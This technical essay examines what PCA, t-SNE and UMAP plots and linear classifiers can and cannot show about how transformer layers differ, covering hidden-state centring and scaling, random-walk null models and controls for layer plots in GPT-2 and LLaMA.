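Subtracting each layer's mean from its hidden states (centring) still leaves some shared structure. Song and Zhong split each hidden state into an overall mean, a part that depends only on the token's position, a part that depends only on the text, and a remainder. They compared the largest singular values and found that, averaged over layers, the positional part was 0.84 times as large as the centred states in GPT-2, but only 0.14 times as large in Llama 2. GPT-2's centred states therefore still contain a large pattern that doesn't depend on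 the particular words. To compare how two layers represent words, one could also subtract the mean for each position.

### Why unit length is not enough

Scaling to unit length removes growth only if every part of the vector grows at the same rate. Suppose that a hidden state at layer l is

h = a(l) c + z

where c is a vector of length 1 that all tokens share, and z is the token's own content, at right angles to c and also of length 1. Suppose too that the content is exactly the same at every layer and only a(l) changes. Dividing h by its length gives

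h / ‖h‖ = (a(l) c + z) / √(a(l)² + 1)

The component along c is 0.71 for every token at a layer where a = 1, and 0.95 at a layer where a = 3. A flat boundary at 0.83 separates the two layers without error, even though each token has the same content in both and the two layers span the same subspace. Subtracting each layer's mean first would leave only z, so the two clouds would coincide.

The order of scaling and centring matters. Scaling the vectors to unit length before centring them leaves the content with a length of 0.71 at one layer and 0.32 at the other.

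These values of a are realistic for GPT-2 small. The average cosine similarity of two independently chosen tokens equals the squared length of the mean of their normalised states, so we can compute the size of the shared part from Timkey and van Schijndel's averages. At layer 8 their average was 0.461, which gives the mean a length of 0.68 and corresponds to a = 0.92. At layer 12 it was 0.885, which corresponds to a = 2.8. The average starts at 0.626 at layer 1 and falls until layer 8 before it rises. The direction of the mean can also change between layers, which would separate the layers further.

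We should therefore expect layers to remain apart after we scale the hidden states to unit length, whether or not the layers' spans differ. The plots of GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B, which used unit vectors and left out the first tokens, still show a clear progression from layer to layer.

### The classifier's fall from 83% to 64%

When Huang and colleagues scaled the states of GPT-2 medium to unit length, their layer classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 64%. The 19-point drop is not a measure of how much length contributes, nor is the remaining accuracy a measure of how much differences between subspaces contribute.

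A linear classifier can't measure length, because it only computes weighted sums of the coordinates. Length helps it only if the layer means are not zero. If all states share a direction c, a longer state usually has a larger component along c, which a weighted sum can detect. In the draft, the coordinates that contributed most to the scores of early layers mostly contributed negatively, and those that contributed most for late layers mostly contributed positively, as one would expect if some shared component grows with depth.

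That component can be a reliable cue if states at the same layer have similar lengths. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that lengths cluster tightly around a typical value, more tightly in wider models. Huang and colleagues noted that lengths in the early layers of GPT-2 differ little, so length is unlikely to account for the whole score.

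The 64% that remained still includes every difference in the direction of the layer means. The missing control is to subtract each layer's mean before training. For a linear classifier, we can work out the result without running the experiment. Logistic regression, the usual method, gives each state x a probability p(l) of coming from layer l. Let y(l) be 1 if x does come from layer l and 0 if not. Training has found the best weights when, for every layer,

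average of (y(l) − p(l)) x = 0

Suppose every layer's mean is zero and all the weights are zero. Then p(l) is 1/25 for every state, since GPT-2 medium has 25 possible answers, and the condition holds because the states of each layer average to zero. The loss has no other, better minimum, so training finds nothing and the classifier's accuracy is 4%, the same as guessing. Fitting by least squares gives the same result. (Better boundaries may exist, such as the one that reaches 75% on Cloud B, but these methods don't find them.)

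The 83% and the 64% both depend on differences between layer means. Scaling to unit length reduces only some of those differences. The 25 means can differ along at most 24 of the 1,024 directions, and removing those directions from the states would have the same effect as centring the states.

A useful version of the control would centre each layer, equalise the average lengths and then train a nonlinear classifier, such as one that also uses products of pairs of coordinates. If the classifier could still tell the layers apart, their hidden states would have to differ in the shape of their distribution, so offsets and overall length could not be the whole explanation. This result would not show which directions differ.

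### Whether length matters to the model

The length of a hidden state has little effect on what a pre-norm layer computes from it, but it limits how far the layer's update can turn the state. An update of length 30 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns it by about 17 degrees. If the state has grown 4.9-fold, as in GPT-2 XL, the same update turns it by only 3.5 degrees. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes the general case, in which the stream has a typical length of √L after L independent updates of length 1, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite the stream's existing content.

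Models partly compensate by writing larger updates in later layers. Much of the increase may come from the learned scale that multiplies the normalised input. Srivastava and Kanan found that this scale grows with depth across 16 models from nine families. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates grow more slowly than the residual stream. They point out that training usually penalises large weights, which discourages full compensation. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, deeper models had larger variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively. Its analysis predicts that the late layers of a very deep model will pass their input on almost unchanged. Neighbouring late layers may then be hard to tell apart once we remove differences in vector length, because each layer changes so little.

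Two proposals deal with this in opposite ways. LayerNorm Scaling divides the normalised input of layer l by √l to slow the growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this did not discernibly increase how much models use their later layers. Srivastava and Kanan's method, LayerRoPE, lets the stream grow. It scales down each layer's input and scales up the update the layer adds to the stream, using a few learned numbers that depend on depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream had 4 to 100 times the variance of the standard design's, and the method needed an estimated 3.4 times less computation to reach the same loss. Long residual vectors are evidently not harmful in themselves if the updates grow with them.

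Srivastava and Kanan also argue that the growth reflects a code for depth. In Llama 2 7B, the scale vectors before the MLPs get longer from layer to layer and turn through an arc of about 143 degrees. About 99% of their coordinates follow the same upward path, and the other 1% cause the turning. But these vectors are weights, which each layer applies after normalisation. They show that layers read the residual stream differently depending on depth, which doesn't require the hidden states to encode which layer they come from.

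Shared offsets can matter a lot to a model. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and the model's perplexity became infinite. When the researchers set these activations to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 on one of three text collections and hardly changed on the other two. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

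Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that removing the coordinates that dominate similarity in GPT-2's final layer hardly changed its predictions. The two results are compatible because removing coordinates after normalisation, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, doesn't rescale the others, whereas zeroing a massive activation in the residual stream changes the length by which the next layer divides the whole vector.

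For a first token in Llama 2 7B, that division turns the two huge values into about 55 and −32 and shrinks an ordinary value of 0.5 to about 0.01. In an ordinary token, 0.5 would become about 1. First tokens are therefore nearly the same after normalisation, whatever the word, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between them. The middle layers' updates to the huge coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already there, so a first token's state barely changes direction until the late layers cancel those values.

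## What a PCA plot of several layers can and cannot show

A PCA plot reduces each hidden state to two weighted sums of its numbers and discards everything else. The method is simple enough that we can work out which conclusions about layers the plot supports, whether or not the states were first corrected for length and offset.

### How PCA chooses the two axes

Pool the hidden states h from all the layers in question, and let m be their mean. Their covariance is

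C = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the states along v is vᵀCv. PCA finds the direction v₁ that makes this number as large as possible. Among the directions at right angles to v₁, it then finds the v₂ that makes it as large as possible, and so on. Each of these directions, called components, satisfies Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along it. The plot puts every state at the point

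z = (v₁·(h − m), v₂·(h − m))

The share of variance that the plot explains is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the λs.

That share is for the pooled states, and the share for a single layer can be very different. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted 16 components to averaged states from the input and all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, after scaling every layer's cloud to the same size. The components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance. For individual layers, they kept 79% of the variance at a layer in the middle of the model, 52% at the output and only 12% at layer 0, the input. In a plot of such components, the input states would appear as a small clump only because they vary mostly in other directions.

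Some researchers don't subtract the mean. PCA then uses the average of hhᵀ, which equals C + mmᵀ, and finds the directions in which the states are far from zero instead of far from their mean. If m is long, the first component points almost along it. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, where the shared mean makes up most of a typical rescaled state, one of the two axes would therefore mostly show what all the tokens have in common. When several layers are pooled, this axis can still separate them, because the size of the shared part changes with depth. An advantage of not centring is that the plot's origin still represents the zero vector.

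### Separation in the plot and in the full space

Suppose a straight line separates the states of layer 3 from those of layer 9 in the plot. For some pair of numbers a = (a₁, a₂) and some constant c, then, a·z > c for every state from layer 3 and a·z < c for every state from layer 9. Putting in the definition of z gives

a·z = w·h − w·m, where w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

So w·h is above c + w·m for states from layer 3 and below it for states from layer 9. This threshold defines a flat boundary in the full space, and every state is on the same side of that boundary as it is of the line in the plot. If the line misclassifies 5% of the points, the boundary misclassifies the same 5%.

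Layers that overlap in a PCA plot can still be separable in the full space. For example, two layers might each have hidden states with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, 8 along another and 0.1 along a third, with means that differ by 2 along the third axis only. The pooled variances are then 100, 64 and about 1, so a two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two axes, where the layers coincide. The plot captures 99.4% of the variance, but a classifier that uses the third coordinate makes practically no mistakes, because each layer's mean is ten standard deviations from the midpoint between the means.

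A projection can also shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Points that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full space, but a tight cluster may be spread out along directions that the plot omits. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) overlays states from five families of prompts in two-dimensional PCA plots of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The early states are scattered and the late ones form tight clusters, which the paper presents as support for its separate index of convergence. The index could be right, but the plots add little support because the late states could still be far apart in the dimensions not shown.

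For small samples, separation in a PCA plot is better evidence that layers differ than the separability it implies in the full space. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate a few hundred states by layer number, even if those numbers are assigned at random. PCA doesn't use the layer numbers, so randomly assigned groups would almost certainly overlap in the plot.

If the states are scaled to unit length before the PCA, the rule applies to the scaled states. A flat boundary w·h/‖h‖ = b between the scaled states corresponds to w·h = b‖h‖ for the original states, which is a cone unless b is zero.

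Separability concerns the regions that layers occupy, not their spans, as in Cloud A. The shape of a layer's cloud in the plot gives somewhat more information about its span. If one layer's points stretch from left to right and another's from top to bottom, the layers must have different covariances in the full space too. But two clouds with the same shape in the plot may have quite different shapes in the directions the plot omits.

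### The plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* has the most detailed set of layer plots. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo posted it as a paper in November 2025, and ICLR Blogposts published it in 2026. They ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each and LLaMA-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 131,000 tokens per model. The passages came from books published before 1919.

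Ning and colleagues scaled every state to unit length, left out the first token of each passage and fitted an uncentred PCA to the remaining states. To keep the plots readable, they averaged the states before plotting them. They averaged either over passages, which leaves one point per layer for each position, or over positions, which leaves one point per layer for each passage. With either method, the plots show a clear progression from layer to layer in both models.

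The first version also shows a wavy pattern within each layer of GPT-2. It comes from GPT-2's learned position vectors, which form a kind of helix. The pattern is less clear in LLaMA, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention step. So part of the spread within each GPT-2 layer in this plot comes from the position of the words rather than the words themselves.

It is unclear which GPT-2 model the plots show. The paper and the blog post both name GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), which has 36 blocks, but both number the blocks from 0 to 11, which matches the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small. The progression is probably real whichever model was used, but comparing it with other GPT-2 results requires knowing which one it was.

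For LLaMA, Ning and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the states from 4,096 dimensions to 512, then made all the plots from the reduced states. The one-way rule still holds, because two linear projections in a row amount to one linear projection. Their description suggests that they fitted the first PCA before scaling the states to unit length. If so, its components would be weighted towards the late layers, whose states are longer, and the early layers could have lost a larger share of their variance.

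They also plotted the outputs of attention and the MLP before the model adds them to the residual stream. They averaged over passages and used blocks 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and blocks 6 to 27 of LLaMA, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". Attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied separate areas in both models, with or without scaling to unit length. In GPT-2 this could be partly trivial, because every attention and MLP step ends by adding a learned constant vector that is the same for all tokens. LLaMA has no such constants, so its separation must come from what the two steps compute. In both models, the separation is between two kinds of update and runs across many layers, so if anything it counts against the idea that each layer writes to its own part of the space.

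### What averaging hides

Once we average the states, the one-way rule applies only to the averages. Suppose the means of two layers differ by one standard deviation along some direction. The best boundary along that direction then classifies only 69% of individual states correctly. Averaging over 128 independent passages shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √128, or about 11, without changing the means. The means are now more than 11 of these smaller standard deviations apart, so a line separates the averaged points almost without error. The plots can therefore show clean bands even when the individual states of different layers overlap heavily.

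However, Ning and colleagues fitted the PCA to the individual states, so averaging them by layer did not affect the choice of plane. The layers' averages differ along some of the directions in which the full data varies most.

Averaging can also make the change from one layer to the next look simpler than it is. Quemy averaged the states at all positions that precede the same token, such as every position just before "dog", and followed 25,268 of these averages through Pythia-160M. Even the best affine map left about 3% of the variation in their steps between layers unexplained. For 64,000 individual states, the median unexplained share was 17%. Averaging removes the context-specific part of each update, which contains most of the nonlinearity.

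### The arc that a random walk makes

The layers often line up along a smooth curve in these plots, but a random walk produces the same curve, so the curve alone does not show that the processing is organised. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a walk that starts at zero and adds an independent random vector at each step. The paper concerns the path that a network's weights take during training, but the mathematics applies to any sum of steps.

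In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. If they all have length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance between the points after s and t steps as |s − t|. All the distances are therefore fixed in advance, and so is the PCA plot, apart from rotations and reflections, because PCA depends only on distances. For a walk of n steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the variance along component k is proportional to

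1 / (1 − cos(πk/n)) ≈ 2n² / (π²k²)

The variances fall off as 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. About 12 components are enough for 95% of the variance, however many dimensions the space has. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. (The figure for the first component goes back to Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, who were studying the evolution of influenza.)

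The position along component k after t steps is a cosine, cos(πkt/n), with a size proportional to 1/k. Writing A for the size of the first one,

z₁ = A cos(πt/n)

z₂ = (A/2) cos(2πt/n) = z₁²/A − A/2

The last expression describes a parabola. The walk moves steadily from one end to the other, so the points appear in order along a smooth arc even though the steps are independent of one another.

These formulas are for long walks, but a short walk gives similar results. GPT-2 small has 13 states. If the 12 steps between them were perpendicular and equal in length, I calculate, without the long-walk approximation, that the first two principal components would account for 61% and 16% of the variance.

 

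The GPT-2 and LLaMA plots use uncentred PCA. For a long walk that starts at zero, this changes the shares to 81% and 9%, but the points still follow an arc in order.

Scaling the states to unit length doesn't remove the order either. In a random walk from zero, the cosine similarity between the points after s and t steps, where s < t, is √(s/t), so each point is most similar to its neighbours. A sum of unrelated steps would therefore produce the steady progression that Huang and colleagues found after rescaling GPT-2's states.

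A plot of several layers contains many tokens, though, each with its own path. If every token took its own random walk, the steps would cancel in the layer averages, and the layers would not form an arc. The null model must therefore include steps that the tokens share. Real models have such steps. In Quemy's data, a shift common to all tokens made up a median of 76% of the squared length of a step. Even if these common shifts pointed in unrelated directions, the layer means would still trace the arc. The shares of 61% and 15% apply to the path of the means, and the tokens' own variation around the means would change the percentages in a pooled plot.

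Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that when a long random walk has a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of a walk without drift. A first component with far more than 61% of the variance of the layer means would therefore suggest that successive layers push the states in a common direction, or that a few very long updates dominate.

Curvature in a projection can also come from the shape of the cloud of hidden states. Quemy built artificial paths in which every step was affine in all 768 dimensions, apart from added noise. When projected onto 16 principal components, these steps looked nonlinear. A quadratic map predicted them better than an affine map at all 12 transitions, and its advantage was 88% as large as on the real paths. The advantage disappeared when Quemy started from a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance. A bend in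 a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the layers act nonlinearly.

### Controls for a layer plot

One control is to make the same plot from a model with untrained weights. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. In the trained model, the paths formed a tight, curving bundle. After they reset the weights to random values, the states still moved away from their starting points, but along straight, nearly parallel paths. States that all move together occupy different regions at different depths, so the layers can look separate in the plot even when the network is untrained. The curve and the changes in the cloud's shape are more likely than the separation to result from training.

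When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at layer 12 and only diffused around that point, probably because newly initialized weights produce small updates that hardly move the large-norm hidden states of a trained model. An untrained control can therefore fail to form an arc just because its steps are too short, so it needs to be combined with a control whose steps match the trained model's in size.

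Sarfati and colleagues also fed the trained model random tokens. The hidden states followed paths similar to those for real text, although a flat boundary could separate the two sets at every layer. Much of the shared path evidently doesn't depend on the text making sense.

One can match the size of the updates by keeping each update's length and randomizing its direction. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) did this in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* for 12 encoder models, which are transformers that read a whole text at once. They took one word from each of 100 sentences, made 1,000 random paths per word and measured the angle between successive updates. In the large version of BERT, 633 of 2,300 angles were below 80 or above 100 degrees, compared with none in the random paths.

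Real updates are clearly not independent draws from all directions, but that null hypothesis is very easy to reject. In 1,024 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is almost always within a few degrees of 90. If the updates were random but varied evenly within 30 dimensions, about a third of the angles would fall outside 80 to 100 degrees. The result may therefore occur because layers write in a limited number of directions, which would not require the curved space that Di Sipio and colleagues propose. A better control would draw random updates with the same covariance as the real ones.

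A real path can need about as many principal components as a matched random walk, or many more. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) made this comparison for paths that arise when text is compressed into a few vectors, not for paths through layers. It counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 and the random ones 14.7, so the real paths' low dimension was mostly what any sum of steps would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real paths needed 82.8 and the random ones 51.3.

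Layers that overlap in the first two components may separate in the third and fourth, and by the one-way rule a separation in any pair of components shows that the layers are separate in the full space. The later components can also be compared with those of the random walk, which are cosines of rising frequency with sizes of 1/3, 1/4 and so on relative to the first. If the layer means follow this pattern, the plot is not evidence that the updates are organised.

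The components left out of a plot may strongly affect the model's predictions. Sarfati and colleagues kept only the leading components of the hidden states after each layer and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. The predictions changed little until they kept fewer than about 256 of the 1,024 components. At 256, the KL divergence from the original predictions was about a tenth of what they measured between unrelated texts. A two-component plot therefore omits most of the directions the model needs to predict the next token.

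Another control is to fit the PCA on one layer and use it to plot another, after centring each layer on its own mean. If layer 9 varies along the same main directions as layer 6, its states will spread almost as widely in layer 6's plane as in a plane fitted to layer 9. If they shrink to a small clump, layer 9 varies mostly in other directions. Unlike separation in a pooled plot, this is direct evidence about the layers' spans, though only about the two directions in which each layer varies most.

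### Moving a state within the PCA plane

All these controls concern where the states lie. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) instead moved a state to a new place in a PCA plane and tracked where the model moved it from there. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention step and each MLP, giving 64 states for the last token of each text. They pooled these states over 1,000 texts, subtracted the overall mean and computed the principal components.

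This pooled PCA doesn't support the conclusion that early layers spread their variance over more dimensions than late ones. Hidden states in late layers are longer vectors, so they largely determine the pooled components. Those components would describe early layers poorly even if every layer spread its variance over the same number of dimensions. Fitting a separate PCA to each layer would settle the question.

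For the experiment, they laid a grid over the plane of the first two components, typically with 10 points in each direction. They converted each grid point (z₁, z₂) back into a full hidden state,

x = m + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

and put it in place of the real state at the input to attention in a chosen layer. Then they let the model continue and plotted the path over the next 12 attention and MLP steps. They expected that the model might bring the displaced states back to the normal path, as a valley brings a ball back to its floor.

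The two published versions of the study describe the outcome differently. In the longer version, states displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from the normal path, those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less well, and recovery was best at layers 7, 15 and 23. In Fernando and Guitchounts' shorter conference version, states displaced at layers 0 and 7 were pulled back, while those displaced later moved systematically but not towards their original positions. The versions agree only that states displaced at layer 7 recovered, and the conference version calls the result preliminary.

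Even a clear return to the normal path would be hard to interpret. Suppose the later layers add the same updates whether or not the state was displaced. The displacement then stays the same size, but if the residual stream grows tenfold, the displacement becomes a tenth as large relative to the state. On a plot scaled to fit the late layers, the paths would seem to converge even though the model had corrected nothing. Evidence of correction would have to show that the displacement shrinks in absolute size.

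The injected states are also very unusual, because each keeps only two coordinates of its own and has average values in the other 4,094 directions. It therefore contains almost no information about the text. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the method may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts. It would also help to displace states by the same distance in a random plane. If the model responded in the same way, the PCA plane would not be special.

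The comparison with a valley also has limits. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) point out in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* that every layer applies a different update, whereas an attractor in the strict sense belongs to a single rule applied repeatedly. They instead place two states in the same region if the remaining layers turn them into the same prediction. Applying this definition to the grid would mean recording the model's next-token prediction at each point, which would show whether position in the plane affects what the model writes.

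## What t-SNE and UMAP plots of several layers can and cannot show

t-SNE and UMAP both start by finding each hidden state's near neighbours in the full space. They then search for a layout in the plane that keeps those neighbours together. Unlike PCA, neither method computes a point's position as a weighted sum of the state's numbers. A gap between two groups in the plot therefore doesn't imply a flat boundary between them in the full space.

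### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, gives each state xᵢ a set of weights for the other states:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all other states)

The weights of one state add up to 1, and the width σᵢ determines how quickly they fall with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, and the software finds the σᵢ that gives each state's weights that perplexity. Weights spread evenly over 30 states have a perplexity of 30, so perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours. Typical values are between 5 and 50. For N states, t-SNE then combines the two weights for each pair into p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / (2N).

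Each pair of points yᵢ and yⱼ in the plane gets a matching weight,

q(i,j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

t-SNE weights pairs of points in the plot by a Student t-distribution, which falls more slowly with distance than the Gaussian it uses in the full space. This makes up for the lack of room in a plane, where only three points can all be the same distance apart, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. It also means that states that are moderately far apart in the full space can end up very far apart in the plot without much penalty.

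The original version of t-SNE starts from a small random scatter and moves the points step by step to reduce the KL divergence

loss = Σ p(i,j) log (p(i,j) / q(i,j))

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, which are close neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.46 to the loss. If the two values are swapped, so that the plot has put unrelated states together, the pair's own term is about −0.005, and the only penalty comes from leaving less of the total weight for other pairs. The loss therefore penalises separating neighbours much more than putting unrelated states together.

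### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, use only the k nearest neighbours of each state and give every other state a weight of zero. The weight of a neighbour at distance d is

v(j|i) = exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. That neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for the usual setting of 15 neighbours. It combines the two directions as v = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j).

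In the plane, UMAP uses w = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a is about 1.9 and b about 0.8 by default. Its loss is

Σ v log (v / w) + (1 − v) log ((1 − v) / (1 − w))

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. To save time, the software estimates the second term from randomly drawn points instead of computing it over all pairs.

UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout of the neighbour graph, so linked states begin near each other. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP arguably preserves more large-scale structure than t-SNE. Part of that advantage may come from the starting layout, so a fair comparison would start both methods from the same one.

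Both methods also need a distance measure. With Euclidean distance, the lengths of the hidden states affect which ones count as neighbours. Cosine distance compares only their directions.

### What the neighbour weights leave out

If we multiply all the states of one layer by ten, the distances within the layer grow tenfold, but so do σ and ρ, so the weights within the layer stay the same. Neither method therefore preserves the size or density of a layer's cloud. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, that come out about the same size in the t-SNE plot.

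The plots can also fail to show how far apart groups are. If no state in layer 3 has a neighbour in layer 9, moving layer 9 twice as far away changes none of UMAP's weights and hardly any of t-SNE's. The gap in the plot then depends on the general repulsion between points and the starting layout.

In another of Distill's examples, three clusters have 50 points each, and one pair is five times as far apart as another. t-SNE shows the right arrangement at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters look equally spaced. This is probably because each point has only 49 others in its own cluster, so at a perplexity of 50 some weight must fall on points in other clusters. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity tried gave a good result. A layer plot may have 20,000 states per layer, so with the usual settings a state's weights may all fall within its own layer.

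t-SNE and UMAP also lose linear structure. Suppose many points lie on each of two rings with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 10. Every point's neighbours are on its own ring, so neither method's loss keeps the small ring inside the large one. If the plot shows the rings side by side, a straight line separates them perfectly, although no straight line in the original plane classifies more than 75% of the points correctly (the limit for Cloud B). Ning and colleagues plotted GPT-2's helix of position vectors with PCA rather than UMAP because UMAP doesn't meaningfully preserve such shapes.

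Both methods can also produce clusters from noise. In a Distill article, t-SNE at a perplexity of 2 showed dramatic clusters in 500 random points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can do the same, especially with small, noisy samples.

### Evidence from biology

Biologists have used these methods heavily to plot single cells, and have had to learn which patterns to believe. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE preserved the most near neighbours, while PCA and a related distance-based method best preserved distances overall.

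One of the datasets, 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue between 0 and 120 days old, is much like a sequence of layers. UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters instead of continuous development. Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method based on a neighbour graph, recovered the developmental order as its first coordinate. A UMAP plot with one cluster per layer could therefore appear even if the hidden states change gradually from layer to layer.

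In a plot of 3,450 people's genomes, someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two. But t-SNE and UMAP can find structure that PCA misses. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had converted into 768-number vectors. The first two principal components captured only 6.6% of the variance and showed no clear groups, while t-SNE and UMAP grouped the paragraphs by topic.

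Researchers disagree about how useful such plots are. According to de Bodt and colleagues, Chari and Pachter stress the distortions and compare the plots to art, while Lause and colleagues defend their practical usefulness. De Bodt and colleagues, who include McInnes, recommend using the plots to explore data but not to support definitive claims. This advice is easy to follow for layers, because we know which layer each state came from and can test any apparent grouping in the full space.

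### When a token's nearest neighbours are its own copies

A pooled plot of GPT-2 small contains each token 13 times, once per hidden state. These 13 points may be very close together, since the distance between a token's states before and after a layer is the length of that layer's update. If the updates are short compared with the distances between tokens, t-SNE and UMAP will group the states by token rather than by layer.

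An artificial example shows how this can happen even when PCA separates the layers. Suppose the states of each layer vary independently in all 768 directions, with a standard deviation of 1. Each layer is a copy of the previous one, shifted by 3.4 along the same direction, which was enough for 92% classifier accuracy in the earlier calculation. The pooled states would vary most along that direction, so a PCA plot would show 13 bands in order of depth.

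Two tokens in the same layer are typically √(2 × 768), or about 39, apart, and even the nearest of 20,000 other tokens is about 35 away. But a state in the middle layer is only 3.4 from its copies in the adjacent layers and 20.4 from its copies at either end of the model. Its 12 copies are therefore its 12 nearest neighbours. If UMAP uses 15 neighbours, only three of them are other tokens, and those three get less than 1% of the weight. The plot would mostly show small groups of copies, with many layers mixed in each group.

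This could explain why UMAP failed to separate the layers for Huang and colleagues, although nobody seems to have tested it. (If their first plot left out the input embeddings, each state had 11 copies instead of 12.) The same explanation would also fit the hints of separation in their t-SNE plot. A common perplexity for t-SNE is 30, which is more than the number of copies, so some of the weight has to go to other tokens.

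Real tokens are less evenly spaced than those in the example. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in 400 excerpts, about 20 excerpts will have "the" at any given position. Those 20 tokens start with identical vectors, because GPT-2 adds the same position vector to the same input embedding. At layer 0, these states could fill one another's neighbour lists and leave no room for copies from later layers. Copies may therefore matter more for rare words than for common ones.

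### How to test the explanation

The simplest test, which needs no plot, is to find each state's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space and count how many are the same token at other layers and how many are other tokens from the same layer. If layer had no effect on which states were neighbours, about 8% of neighbours would come from the same layer, since there are 13 layers.

One could also assign each token at random to a single layer and discard its other 12 states. This removes all the copies, but UMAP still might not show 13 clusters. In the artificial example, two different tokens are typically 39.2 apart if they come from the same layer and 39.3 apart if they come from adjacent layers, so a state would have neighbours from several nearby layers. The first and last layers would be easier to distinguish, because a token from one is typically 57 away from a token from the other. UMAP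 would probably show a continuous band ordered by depth, which would support the copy explanation.

Raising the number of neighbours is a weaker test. With 200 neighbours, at most 12 can be copies, but UMAP gives the closest neighbours much more weight, so the copies in the example would still have about two thirds of the total weight.

Cosine distance tests another explanation, that differences in vector length scrambled the neighbours. Two states of length 5 at right angles are about 7.1 apart, but each is only about 5.1 from a state of length 1 at right angles to it. A long state from a late layer can therefore be closer to short states from early layers than to other states from its own layer. Cosine distance removes this effect because it ignores length. It does not remove the copies, and it brings them closer together if they differ mainly in length. So if the layers separate only with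 cosine distance, length is the more likely cause of the original failure.

### UMAP plots of attention and MLP outputs

In their ICLR Blogposts study, Ning and colleagues also made UMAP plots of attention and MLP outputs, using cosine distance and no averaging. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen outputs, then used the fitted model to project a different random set of 500,000. In both GPT-2 and LLaMA, attention and MLP outputs occupied separate areas of the plots.

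Copies can't have influenced these plots much. The 22 LLaMA blocks used for the plots produce 44 outputs for each token, about 5.8 million in total. For each output in a random sample of 100,000, the sample contains on average fewer than one of the other 43 outputs for the same token. The outputs are also updates, so they don't contain one another as successive hidden states do.

UMAP is partly random, so Ning and colleagues ran it several times. Attention and MLP outputs separated in every run, so the separation is unlikely to be an accident of one layout. But all the runs used the same distance measure, so they can't show whether the separation depends on that measure.

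The GPT-2 plots were very stable, but three of the six LLaMA runs they show had a few distant outliers that squeezed all the other points into a small area, severely in one case. They checked 15 of the 64 passages in one run and found outliers in two. One passage had a single outlier, an MLP output at the full stop after the title "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all from the attention step of one block, at characters such as "|" that are common in text tables.

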